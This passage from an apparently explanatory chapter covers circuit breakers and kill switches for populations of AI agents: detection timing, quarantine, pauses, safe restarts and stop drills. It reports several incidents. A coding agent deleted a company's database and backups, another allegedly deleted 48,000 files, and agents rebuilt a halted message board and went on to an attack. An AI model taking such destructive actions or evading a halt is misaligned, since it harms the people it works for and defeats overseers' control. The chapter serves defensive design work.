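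False alarms also tend to cluster, since one busy minute often follows another, so the 53 trips might come from a dozen busy afternoons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on earlier ones, which may suit language models better than comparing every observation with one fixed pattern.

### Why fewer false alarms mean slower detection

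At first, a runaway loop looks like a busy but normal period. To keep false alarms rare, a monitor has to wait until activity is too high, or has stayed high for too long, for chance to be a plausible explanation, and the loop keeps growing in the meantime. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistical research, describes this as the field's basic trade-off: a higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

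*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how the mathematician Gary Lorden formalized the problem in 1971. He set a minimum average run length, then looked for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 10,000 checks.

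Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. Ram and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of a million is 13.8, so in this case making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only about 50 percent to the delay.

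Nagaraj and Lee use a formula of this kind for the expected delay:

delay = Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / *I*)

Here Δ is the time between checks, α is the chance of a false alarm at each check, and *I* measures how clearly one check separates abnormal behaviour from normal. The formula includes a half because trouble starts, on average, midway between two checks. With one check per minute and an *I* of 2, chosen for illustration, the delay is about 5.1 minutes when α is 1 in 10,000 and 7.4 minutes when α is 1 in a million.

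Under the formula, checking twice as often halves the delay only if each check is still as informative, and a count over 30 seconds usually provides less information than a count over a minute. Checking more often mainly helps when the earlier checks were too infrequent.

Detectors get close to the shortest possible delay by accumulating evidence. CUSUM (cumulative sum), the best-known method, adds up how far each count exceeds an allowance and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. In the example of 400 independent messages a minute, suppose the allowance is 410 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 150. If the next five counts are 430, 435, 440, 445 and 450, the totals are 20, 45, 75, 110 and 150, and the alarm sounds in the fifth minute. All five counts are well below 474, the trip level for a single-minute trigger that raises false alarms about as often. CUSUM works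 well for a moderate rise that persists, but a single-minute trigger is just as fast when activity suddenly jumps tenfold.

### Comparing the delay with the escape time

In an invented example, activity among a group of agents doubles every 20 seconds, and harm begins at 64 times the normal level. Activity reaches that level after six doublings, so the escape time is 120 seconds. A trigger set at four times the normal level fires after two doublings, at 40 seconds, which leaves 80 seconds before harm begins.

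That is enough for an automatic stop that takes 35 seconds, the figure OpenAI gives for its Control Room system. The agents would stop at 75 seconds, with activity at about 13 times normal. But a person who needs five minutes to decide can't prevent the harm at any trip level, because five minutes is longer than the whole escape time.

The trigger may also fire later than the calculation suggests, because many monitors report an average over the last minute, which includes the quieter seconds before the surge. In this example, actual activity reaches four times normal at 40 seconds, but the one-minute average doesn't reach that level until 65 seconds, when actual activity is already 9.5 times normal. The 35-second stop has to start by 85 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to spare. If the monitor calculates the average only once a minute, the stop will come too late about two-thirds of the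 time.

A seasonal peak shortens the time available. Suppose that during a big sale, normal activity is five times its usual level, and the operator has raised the baseline to match. The shared service still fails at 64 times the usual level, now less than four doublings away, so the escape time falls to about 74 seconds. A trigger at four times the raised baseline still fires at 40 seconds, leaving 34 seconds, one fewer than the automatic stop needs. The operator would have to trip at a lower multiple when false alarms are most likely, or start the sale with some agents already slowed.

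The escape time is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on both the branching ratio and how fast agents respond to each other. A designer who is unsure should plan for the shortest plausible time.

Nagaraj and Lee's condition compares averages, so it needs a margin. In their model, the chance of harm rises steeply as the delay approaches the escape time, and is already more than half when the two are equal. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards a limit it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds. If it checked every 30 seconds, their formula would give a delay of over 17 minutes. The drift in that example is steady, but a cascade accelerates, so a designer can't reuse their escape-time formula for a cascade.

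If the delay is too long, adding monitors may not help much. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors reading the same log share its errors. If half of each monitor's error variance is shared, using ten monitors instead of one reduces the variance by 45 percent, and using a million reduces it by almost 50 percent. Adding a monitor that reads a different source helps more. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend recording the actions agents attempt as well as those they complete. If a payment network already caps agents at 500 payments a minute, a monitor of completed payments will show 500 a minute even when agents are attempting 5,000.

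The other option is to lengthen the escape time. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give providers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. Suppose the agents in the doubling example respond every two seconds, and a rule makes them wait another eight. Activity now doubles every 100 seconds and the escape time is ten minutes. A trigger at four times normal activity fires at 200 seconds and leaves 400 seconds, enough for the five-minute human decision. However, the rule also delays every ordinary transaction by eight seconds.

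### Actions that finish before any alarm

The escape time of a single action can be close to zero. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. A 35-second stop would have been too slow, and stopping the agent after it had sent the call probably would not have prevented the deletion.

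Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention over monitoring comes down to timing. When an irreversible action takes no time, a monitor learns of it only once it has happened. If such actions occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one within a time *T* is

1 − e<sup>−Λ*T*</sup>

and nothing about the monitoring appears in the formula. At a rate of one in 1,000 days, the chance over a year is about 31 percent, with one monitor or a thousand. Only prevention lowers it, by taking the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. If that cuts the rate to one in 10,000 days, the chance falls to 3.6 percent.

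The PocketOS loss had several preventable causes. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that, according to Crane, Railway deleted the data without asking for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live database, and the agent's credentials had overly broad permissions. A three-month-old backup survived, which limited the permanent loss.

Nagaraj and Lee explicitly assume that the rate of irreversible actions depends only on what the agent is able to do, and that no control used while the agent is running can change it. Their result follows almost immediately from this assumption. Their simulation also shows the same risk under every kind of monitoring, but this was almost inevitable because the simulation draws the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitors.

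The assumption fits a mistake that comes without warning, as the PocketOS deletion seems to have done, but fits badly when warning signs come first. If a runaway cascade makes destructive mistakes more likely, a breaker that stops the cascade at 75 seconds also prevents a deletion that would have come at 100 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee let the danger vary with the agent's behaviour in one version of the model, but the result holds there only because they assume that the controls can't change that behaviour either.

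The rest of the chapter needs similar caution because the paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary and all its parameter values are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee call their simplified picture of an agent's risk "a deliberate caricature", and in their simulation the delay formula was off by about 14 percent. They leave open how often real agents take irreversible actions. The paper is a good argument for putting prevention first, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much risk remains.

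Nagaraj and Lee also discuss actions that take some time to become final, such as a deletion that can still be cancelled. Monitoring starts to help once the cancellation period is longer than the detection delay plus the reaction time, which is 40 + 35 = 75 seconds in the doubling example. They classify this waiting period as prevention because someone has to build it in before the agent runs. If Railway had kept deleted volumes recoverable for a day, PocketOS would have had time to notice.

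A halt can also limit repeated harm, which their formula leaves out because it covers only the chance of a first catastrophe. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If the agent deleted files at a steady pace, a trigger that fired when the deletions began and took 35 seconds to stop it would have saved about two-thirds of the files.

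Suppose a faulty update leads 1,000 companies' agents to delete their databases at random moments over ten minutes. Total traffic hardly changes, but whole-database deletions are normally close to zero, so a trigger that counts them can safely trip at the fifth, about three seconds in. If stopping the agents then takes 35 seconds, roughly 63 companies lose their data. Saving those 63 would have taken a confirmation step or a waiting period before the update went out.

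## Slowing, isolating, stopping and restarting

A trigger can slow or isolate agents instead of stopping them outright. Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered response for the agent market they describe. It ranges from automatically raising transaction costs, or limiting how often particular agents or sub-markets can make requests, to pausing all "non-essential" activity. Quarantine, which cuts some agents off from the rest, is between these in severity. The paper lists it separately, as a response to agents whose abilities or numbers are growing too fast, but it could also contain a cascade.

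### Fees and rate limits

A fee on each interaction discourages actions that are barely worth taking. Tomašev and colleagues are thinking of agents that haggle by brute force or query a service constantly because each request costs almost nothing. They borrow the idea from proposals to tax financial transactions and acknowledge that it has downsides.

Suppose the branching ratio is 1.5 and a one-cent fee leads agents to drop 40 percent of their reactions. The ratio falls to 0.9 and the cascade dies out. But one cent won't deter a purchasing agent that is trying to buy $20,000 worth of a scarce part.

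The fee is proportionally largest for tiny payments. One cent is about 3 percent of the average x402 payment of 32 cents, but ten times the price of a request that costs a tenth of a cent. A false alarm would therefore hurt sellers of cheap data and their customers most. It would also penalise agents that double-check, since every confirmation is another interaction. An operator can avoid penalising them by leaving confirmations and cancellations free. It should also refund the fees after a false alarm, because otherwise it would profit from its own mistakes.

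A rate limit caps activity. If 1,000 agents can each send at most ten requests a minute, the total can't exceed 10,000 a minute, whatever the branching ratio. A cascade may continue at the cap, so the cap has to be below the level that does harm. A per-agent limit does nothing when each agent acts only once, like the simulated traders that each sold everything in a single order after reading a fake headline. A limit on the whole sub-market would spread such orders over time.

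False alarms from per-agent limits affect the busiest agents, including some that are busy for good reasons. For example, a hospital group that buys for 50 sites through one agent will reach the limit long before a single clinic does.

### Quarantine and a general pause

Quarantine ends all contact between the suspect agents and everyone else, who can carry on. It works only if the operator guesses correctly which agents are involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide published on 16 October 2026, recommends automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

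If "similar" means every agent on the same model, a false alarm could stop work at thousands of unrelated businesses and hold up anyone waiting for a delivery or payment from them. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, where a pause mostly delays research.

A general pause doesn't require anyone to guess which agents are involved, but everyone pays for a false alarm. Suppose a pause costs 10,000 companies $50 each per minute, or $7.5 million in total for 15 minutes. The looser setting in the earlier example produces about 53 false alarms a year, which would cost roughly $400 million. The stricter setting produces about one every two years, which would cost roughly $4 million a year. A fee that costs each company $1 over the same 15 minutes would cost $530,000 a year at the looser setting. A designer can therefore set a low trip level for the fee and a much higher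 one for the pause.

Some caution is worth a loss of efficiency. In May 2026, according to the vendor newsletter TinyFish, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations adopting agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

### Buying time for a decision

A mild response can give people time to decide on a stronger one. In the earlier example of activity that doubles every 20 seconds, a trigger at four times the normal level leaves four doublings, or 80 seconds, before harm begins. If a fee or rate limit immediately slowed the growth to one doubling every 90 seconds, 360 seconds would remain. A person could take five minutes to decide and still have time for a 35-second stop, with 25 seconds to spare. But if the fee took ten seconds to apply, activity would go through half a doubling in that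 time, and harm would begin 325 seconds after the trigger, ten seconds before the stop was complete.

The designer also has to choose what happens if nobody decides in time. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI says staff paged about its most severe monitoring alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An ecosystem-level trigger could use the same default with a shorter deadline. For example, it could charge the fee at once and quarantine the agents five minutes later unless someone cancels the alarm.

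In cyber defence too, an automated response can break working systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests defenders estimate the risk of each action and automate the lowest-risk ones, which often only advise a person. Advice alone is too slow against a cascade that does harm within two minutes. The designer therefore has to automate an action that will hurt people if it is wrong, and should choose one that is easy to undo.

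### Dividing agents into groups

An operator can also isolate agents from each other without deciding which ones are at fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, splitting the population into separate groups can stop a cascade from growing.

Suppose reactions spread evenly across the population and each action sets off 1.5 more. If the operator divides the agents into two equal groups and blocks all contact between them, half of those reactions can't happen, so each action sets off only 0.75 more. With *m* equal groups, the branching ratio falls from η to η / *m*. A cascade dies out when the ratio is below 1, so two groups are enough at a ratio of 1.5, but a ratio of 5 takes six.

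Any links that survive between groups weaken the effect. If a share *c* of the former contact between groups continues, the ratio becomes

(η / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

With two groups and an original ratio of 1.5, the cascade can continue if a third of the contact between groups survives. With six groups and an original ratio of 5, it can continue if only 4 percent survives. Using ten groups at the same ratio would raise that threshold to 11 percent, but each buyer could then reach only a tenth of the suppliers.

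Blocked agents may also replace their lost partners. If an agent's instructions call for three quotes, it may get all three from suppliers in its own group. The ratio then stays at 1.5, because the division has redirected the reactions without removing any. The operator would also have to limit how many requests each agent can send.

In practice, connections between agents are rarely spread evenly, so the choice of groups matters. Dividing agents by company or region causes little disruption, because few connections cross those boundaries. But if the agents in a loop mostly deal with others in their own region, dividing by region leaves the loop intact.

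In the earlier example of buyers and suppliers, each request led to 2 quotes and each quote to 0.6 further requests. Splitting the market into two groups, each with half the buyers and half the suppliers, would be better than separating all buyers from all suppliers, which would end the cascade but also stop all trade. With two groups, the figures would fall to 1 quote and 0.3 requests. The cascade would shrink by 70 percent on every round trip while trade continued within each group, though some buyers would lose their cheapest supplier.

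Nagaraj and Lee add that a compromised agent can spread harmful behavior by persuasion as well as through technical links. If an operator blocks shared files and login credentials between groups but leaves email open, an agent in one group could still persuade agents in another to take a harmful action. Once persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, cutting the technical links between groups no longer limits the spread. Dividing agents into groups also helps little when a fault in a shared model affects every group at once.

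An operator has to prepare the division in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to intended communication channels, using each piece of infrastructure only once where possible, and mapping the routes that agents might use without permission. In OpenAI's July incident, a division that overlooked the internal server would have left the agents' message board working.

### What a stopped agent leaves running

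Suppose a company's purchasing agent is buying 500 parts for $20,000. At 10:00:00 it places the order with a supplier, at 10:00:04 it sends a payment instruction, and at 10:00:06 it asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery. It also schedules a job in the company's software that will order the parts from another supplier at 10:30 unless the agent records a confirmation. At 10:00:10 a trigger trips and the agent stops.

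| Left behind | What happens if nobody acts | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Order with the supplier | The supplier ships 500 parts | The supplier |
| Pending payment | The payment network pays $20,000 | The payment network, until the payment is final |
| Task with the freight agent | The agent books a truck, and may ask a third agent to insure the load | The freight company |
| Scheduled job | The software orders another 500 parts, because the stopped agent can't record the confirmation | Whoever runs the scheduling software |

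The halt has stopped the purchasing agent but none of its work. It has even caused the second order, which would not have gone out if the agent had kept running. Stopping only some of the work can also cause problems. If the payment network cancels the payment but nobody tells the supplier, the supplier ships goods that nobody has paid for.

Gulf News makes the same point about payments, and warns that work can continue in connected services even when a dashboard shows no activity. Tomašev and colleagues say that overseers can reliably interrupt a group of agents only if they track every task the agents have delegated. Message identifiers would also help. If the freight booking and the insurance request both carried the original order's identifier, the purchasing company could ask each firm to stop everything under that number.

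The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. Gulf News adds that this may mean cutting agents' network access and their links to the machines that run their models, as well as ending their processes.

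Cutting the network is the surest way to stop an agent, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling orders it has already placed. Stock markets avoid this problem by letting traders cancel orders during a halt. An operator could keep one route open for cancellations, controlled by staff or a simple program because the agent's own judgement is in doubt. But if 1,000 companies automatically cancelled their orders in the same minute, suppliers' agents might react and start a new cascade. Holding payments and shipments for a fixed period would probably be safer, because people could still choose to complete them.

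The supplier also has to know whom to contact about a halted agent's order. The NCSC advises organisations to make it easy for others to identify their agents' activity, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Together, these would let the supplier recognise the order as the agent's and ask what to do with it.

### Restarting without a second surge

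Stocks reopen through an auction, which matches waiting buy and sell orders at one price. Agents' requests don't offset each other in this way, so a service has to deal with each one after a halt.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and agents normally send 600. A 15-minute pause leaves 9,000 requests waiting. After reopening, the service can handle 400 extra requests a minute, so it clears the backlog in 22.5 minutes. But many agents resend a request that gets no answer. If every agent does this once a minute and the service queues every copy, 72,000 requests will be waiting when it reopens. Clearing them would take three hours, even if the agents stopped resending at that point.

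The copies can also cause duplicate purchases. If an order went through just before the pause but the confirmation didn't, the agent may order again. Developers can prevent this by giving each task a unique identifier and programming the service to ignore repeats.

A safer restart could follow these steps.

1. **Settle unfinished work.** Staff find out whether each order, payment and delegated task is complete, cancelled or still pending, and switch off scheduled jobs that no longer make sense. They should check the records of the company that received each request, not just the agent's own account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account as a claim, not as evidence.
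2. **Check the controls.** The October guide tells operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to National Law Review. It also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If agents broke into anything, the operator has to revoke the credentials they used and rebuild the affected systems.
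3. **Ask what agents still want to do.** Some of the waiting requests will be out of date. Each agent submits a new list, and the operator adds the lists up before anything runs. If 100 companies' agents want four times as many parts as the suppliers have, the operator learns this before the orders go out. The lists have to stay secret, or agents will react to each other's.
4. **Release the agents in stages.** The operator starts with a random tenth of them and watches the branching ratio before releasing more.

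A full release can be unsafe even if the first stage is calm. Suppose the cause of the cascade remains and the ratio for the whole population is still 1.5. With a random half of the agents running, each action reaches only about half as many agents as usual, so the ratio is about 0.75. The cascade returns when the other half joins. The operator should therefore continue only if the measured ratio is smaller than the share of agents released. With a tenth released, the measured ratio would be about 0.15 for the faulty population and 0.05 for a healthy one with a true ratio of 0.5. In 1,000 actions, that would mean about 150 reactions for the faulty population and 50 for the healthy one.

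This test works only if the operator chooses which agents to release at random. If the operator released one company at a time and each company's agents dealt mainly with each other, the ratio wouldn't shrink in proportion to the share of agents running. Agents that replace missing partners would also push the measured ratio up, but that error is on the safe side because it delays the release of a healthy population. The stages should be short, because a partial release leaves many jobs stuck. With half the agents running, only about a quarter of the jobs that need two agents have both.

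The trip level also has to rise in step with the number of agents released. If all the agents together normally send 400 messages a minute and the trigger is set at 1,200, the first tenth released could send 30 times their normal 40 before tripping it. A level of 120 would keep the trigger at three times normal traffic, with some allowance added for the backlog. The operator should also leave the minutes of the halt out of the baseline, or normal traffic will look like a surge.

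If an agent still in training sets off a halt and then gets extra time to finish its task, training may reward whatever caused the halt. National Law Review reports that the October guide calls for recovery procedures that don't reinforce the behaviour behind an incident or make it harder to detect later.

It is less clear when a halt should end. Most market halts last a fixed time, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Tomašev and colleagues propose resuming full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The October guide says senior leadership should be satisfied with the risk before agents resume, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

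Waiting for an explanation before restarting is sensible after a break-in, but after a false alarm it could keep thousands of businesses closed. An open-ended halt would also strengthen the magnet effect. As a compromise, fees and rate limits could expire automatically, while a quarantine or general pause would need approval to end and have a fixed date for the next decision. Some effects will still surface after the restrictions end. TechRadar reported that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days.

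### Which services keep running

Tomašev and colleagues don't define the "non-essential" activity that a general pause would stop. A market-wide halt can cover every stock because a 15-minute wait to trade rarely endangers anyone, but agents may be doing work that people need minute by minute, such as ordering blood for a hospital or balancing a power grid. They may also be defending against an attack, as Hugging Face's security agents were in July.

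Every exemption leaves part of a cascade running. If reactions spread evenly, ending a cascade with a branching ratio of 5 requires stopping more than 80 percent of agents, so fewer than 20 percent can be exempt.

That limit is easier to reach than it looks, because exempt agents depend on others. Suppose each one needs the agents of two suppliers, and each of those needs two more. The exemption must then cover seven agents for every one on the original list, so a list of 3 percent of the population grows to 21 percent. Companies also have a reason to call their own agents essential, since an exempt agent can keep buying while its competitors wait.

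Exempting particular actions instead of whole companies would keep the list shorter. During a pause, a hospital's agent could order blood but not office furniture. A security agent could defend its owner's systems but not act on anyone else's, so an attacker posing as a defender would gain less from the exemption. A service whose staff can take over by phone may not need an exemption.

Exempt actions still need a limit. If a hospital normally orders 40 units of blood an hour, a limit of 80 leaves room for an emergency and would still stop a runaway loop. The same limit could apply when the monitor fails. The October guide calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages, but stopping a hospital's orders because a monitor has crashed could do more harm than a runaway loop.

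Operators have to agree on exemptions before any alarm, because nobody can judge competing claims in the two minutes a fast cascade allows.

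## Testing the trigger and guarding against its misuse

An operator can test a trigger by replaying past activity through it to measure false alarms and detection delay, by simulating a population of agents to explore how they might respond, or by stopping real agents in a drill to check that the stop works. Waiting for a real emergency is a poor substitute, since even after four market-wide halts in March 2020, the SEC found inconclusive evidence on whether the halts had calmed prices.

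### Replaying past activity

In a replay, the operator feeds old records into the monitor and notes when it would have tripped. The records should include ordinary days as well as incidents. The operator should set the trip level using one part of the records and test it on another, because a level that fits the known incidents too closely may miss the next one.

A monitor that makes *N* checks on normal records without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 3/*N*, by a common rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence. An operator who claims a rate of one false alarm per million minutes would need 3 million clean minutes, or nearly six years of records, to support that claim.

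A replay also assumes that whatever followed the trip would not have happened. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) simulated posts spreading among agents, then cut off each finished cascade after its first step. The cut removed only 11.7 percent of the hateful activity but 74 percent of the harmless cascade, which had spread in longer chains. Such a test can show that a trigger based on chain length would mostly hit harmless activity.

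Replaying old records can't show how agents would react to an intervention. In the same study, hateful cascades grew by 1.7 to 54.9 percent when posts in the simulation carried warning labels, possibly because hostile agents took the label as a reason to pay attention.

### Simulating a population of agents

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. Breeden said the aim is to find which aspects of the agents' design could drive herding, where many of them make the same trade at once.

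The poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists exploring interventions among the project's aims, and these could include circuit breakers. In June 2026 BIS still listed the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report to come. The project studies how managers divide up a portfolio, so it may reveal little about cascades that last minutes.

Two other experiments from 2026 measured a breaker's effect. The more relevant one is Wang and Saxena's simulated market, which has one stock with a true value of $100 and runs for an hour in one-second steps. They set the agents' behaviour by asking each of the three language models 324 times what it would do in various market situations. Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. Other traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above.

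Wang and Saxena tested this market with a fake headline, a moderate sell order, and a larger sell order that causes a fall about as large as the one in 2010. They then added an automatic freeze that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. They also added a loss limit that stops any agent that has lost 3 percent. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model.

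| Setting | Fake headline | Moderate sell order | 2010-sized sell order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents with loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents with freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze removed all the extra damage the agents did in the two sell-order cases, and most of it after the headline. LULD removed much less of it. Wang and Saxena explain that the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price.

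The freeze worked partly because it is very sensitive. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that it trips when the price falls about 0.2 percent within a minute, whereas the LULD band is 5 percent wide. This sensitivity also causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, 400 agents based on Google's Gemini set off 2.4 freezes on average, which stopped them from trading for up to 24 minutes. DeepSeek agents set off 0.6. Loosening the trip level from three standard deviations of normal price movement to five cut these figures to 1.5 and 0.2. With the loss limit also in place, the looser freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

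The experiment also shows why a designer should test the response as well as the trip level. Wang and Saxena tried a loss limit that sold an agent's shares instead of stopping the agent. Under it, the stock lost more than half its price in 400 of the 450 shocks, as one agent's selling pushed others to their limits. Small investors' stop orders set off the same kind of chain of selling in 2010.

These results depend heavily on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, instead of every run, and in 97 percent of runs with 600 agents. The agents also had no way to anticipate a freeze, because the questions Wang and Saxena put to the models didn't mention one.

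*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested a breaker that freezes an individual agent when its recent dealings look too harmful. Four of the seven scripted agents were opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The researchers measured the agents' total gains and the expected share of accepted dealings that were harmful.

| Freeze level | Harmful share | Total gains |
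|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (strictest) | 33.5% | 38 |
| 0.35 | 30.0% | 109 |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 144 |
| 0.65 | 32.7% | 147 |

The strictest level destroyed most of the gains and made the remaining dealings slightly more harmful, possibly because it froze honest agents too. This breaker isn't an ecosystem-level trigger, and scripted agents can't adapt to it, as Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge. But an operator could use a table like this to present its own choice of trip level.

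### Making a simulation realistic enough

Simulated activity can be smoother than real traffic when every agent acts on a common clock. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a simulator asked its language-model agents for a decision every active hour, they acted at almost regular intervals, with no bursts. A trigger calibrated on such activity would probably trip too easily on real traffic.

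The researchers produced bursts by using a Hawkes process to set when each agent acted and the language model to generate what it did. This also cut the number of model calls from about 28,000 to under 1,000. But a Hawkes process has its branching ratio built in, so a designer can't use this kind of simulation to learn what the ratio would be among real agents.

Simple scripted agents may be good enough to find tipping points. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated depositors deciding whether to withdraw their money, first with language models and then with a short formula. In both versions, runs began at about the same strength of influence between banks. The simulation had only 50 depositors per bank, all of whom could see the bank's true condition, so real banks may have a different tipping point. Still, a designer could search thousands of settings with scripted agents and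 check the important ones with language models.

Language models are less suitable as substitutes for people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared the two in the same trading experiment and found that the models did not reproduce human behavior. An operator whose agents deal with human customers therefore needs records of how those customers behave.

A fair comparison of responses requires running each one on the same emergency. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated market that replays one crash under every available intervention. A language-model agent experiments in one version of the market, then chooses an intervention, which the researchers score in a separate version. An operator could compare a fee, a quarantine and a pause in this way, and would avoid choosing whichever happened to suit one set of random events.

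### Stop drills

Stock exchanges rehearse market-wide halts on Saturdays. OPRA (2025), the body that distributes US options prices, scheduled four tests for 2026, in April, July, September and December. Three of them also include a practice switch to a backup data centre. Only the September test includes Level 3, the full-day closure.

Firms that an exchange designates must join at least one test a year. Afterwards, they must attest that they can do, or have attempted to do, the four things listed in NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

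- Receive and process halt messages.
- Receive and process the messages that end a halt.
- Receive and process the market data that matters for halts.
- Send orders after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt as they usually would.

A firm only has to attempt the test, so it can fail and still complete the form, though it should tell the exchange which messages it couldn't process. The SEC had objected to an earlier version of the testing rule, which didn't require the NYSE itself to take part. A test like this can show that messages arrive but not that 7 percent is the right level. It would also miss any link that doesn't use the message feeds, such as the conference call with CME, unless the operators rehearse the call too.

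For AI agents, Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to include agents working as a team.

A drill should also start new agents after the stop and check whether they resume what the old ones were doing. According to *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026), this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, after the experiments were halted and the software repository that agents were using as a message board was wiped. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

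The drill should also interrupt agents in the middle of a task. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. When they blocked the schedule before the assistant read it, no wrong commands reached the lamp. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant started work, an average of 13 more wrong commands got through per run, because the assistant had already stored the error. Blocking every device stopped those commands but also disabled an unrelated automation agent.

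Zhan and colleagues built a system that records which agents have read which data and stops only the affected actions. After a late alert, it let no wrong lamp commands through and left the automation agent running. The system requires every action to pass through its own software, and they didn't design it for agents that try to evade it.

Their timing results suggest that a drill on a quiet day can understate how long a stop takes. In pilot runs, 99 percent of stop commands took effect within about a third of a second, so they planned for 0.4 seconds. In the main runs, reaching 99 percent took 2.3 seconds at the busiest site.

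### How participants can undermine a trigger

If agents expect a halt, they may act early, as sellers in China seem to have done in January 2016. A purchasing agent has reason to rush because an order completed before a pause may get the last of the parts. The operator can remove this advantage by holding every order for a minute before completing it. If the trigger trips during that minute, the operator treats the order like one that arrives during the pause. If agents order 2,000 parts in the minute before a pause and another 2,000 during it, and suppliers have 1,000, each agent gets a quarter of what it ordered. The operator would have to cap each order at the agent's usual quantity, or agents would ask for more than they need.

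A simulation can measure this magnet effect directly. The designer runs the same population twice and tells the agents about the trigger in only one run. Any extra activity near the trip level in that run comes from the agents knowing about the trigger.

Someone might also cause a halt on purpose, for example to stop a competitor's agents on a busy day. Clear market cases of this are hard to find, but people have faked the conditions for a halt. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, and Nasdaq halted the stock. The hoaxer had bet on the price falling. Wang and Saxena note that an attacker could profit in the same way from agents that sell on a fake headline, without breaking into any of them.

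The best protection is to base the trigger on a measure that is expensive to move. The MWCB Working Group preferred an index of 500 companies to a single traded product, partly because a brief imbalance of orders in one product could trip the halt by mistake. A count of agent payments offers little protection, since tripling x402's average rate of 340 payments a minute for 15 minutes would cost about $27 at the fees Ling and colleagues found.

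An operator can make the trigger harder to set off deliberately by capping how much any one owner adds to the signal. If the cap is 1 percent of normal traffic, tripling the count takes about 200 owners that the operator accepts as separate. The cap would also hide a genuine runaway at a single company, so each company needs its own limit as well.

The opposite trick is to spread activity so that no single meter measures all of it. Traders can divide their orders among several brokers, none of which knows the total. In 2011 the SEC began requiring very large traders to register and give all their brokers the same identifying number. Regulators can then add up a trader's orders, but only afterward, which is too late for a live trigger.

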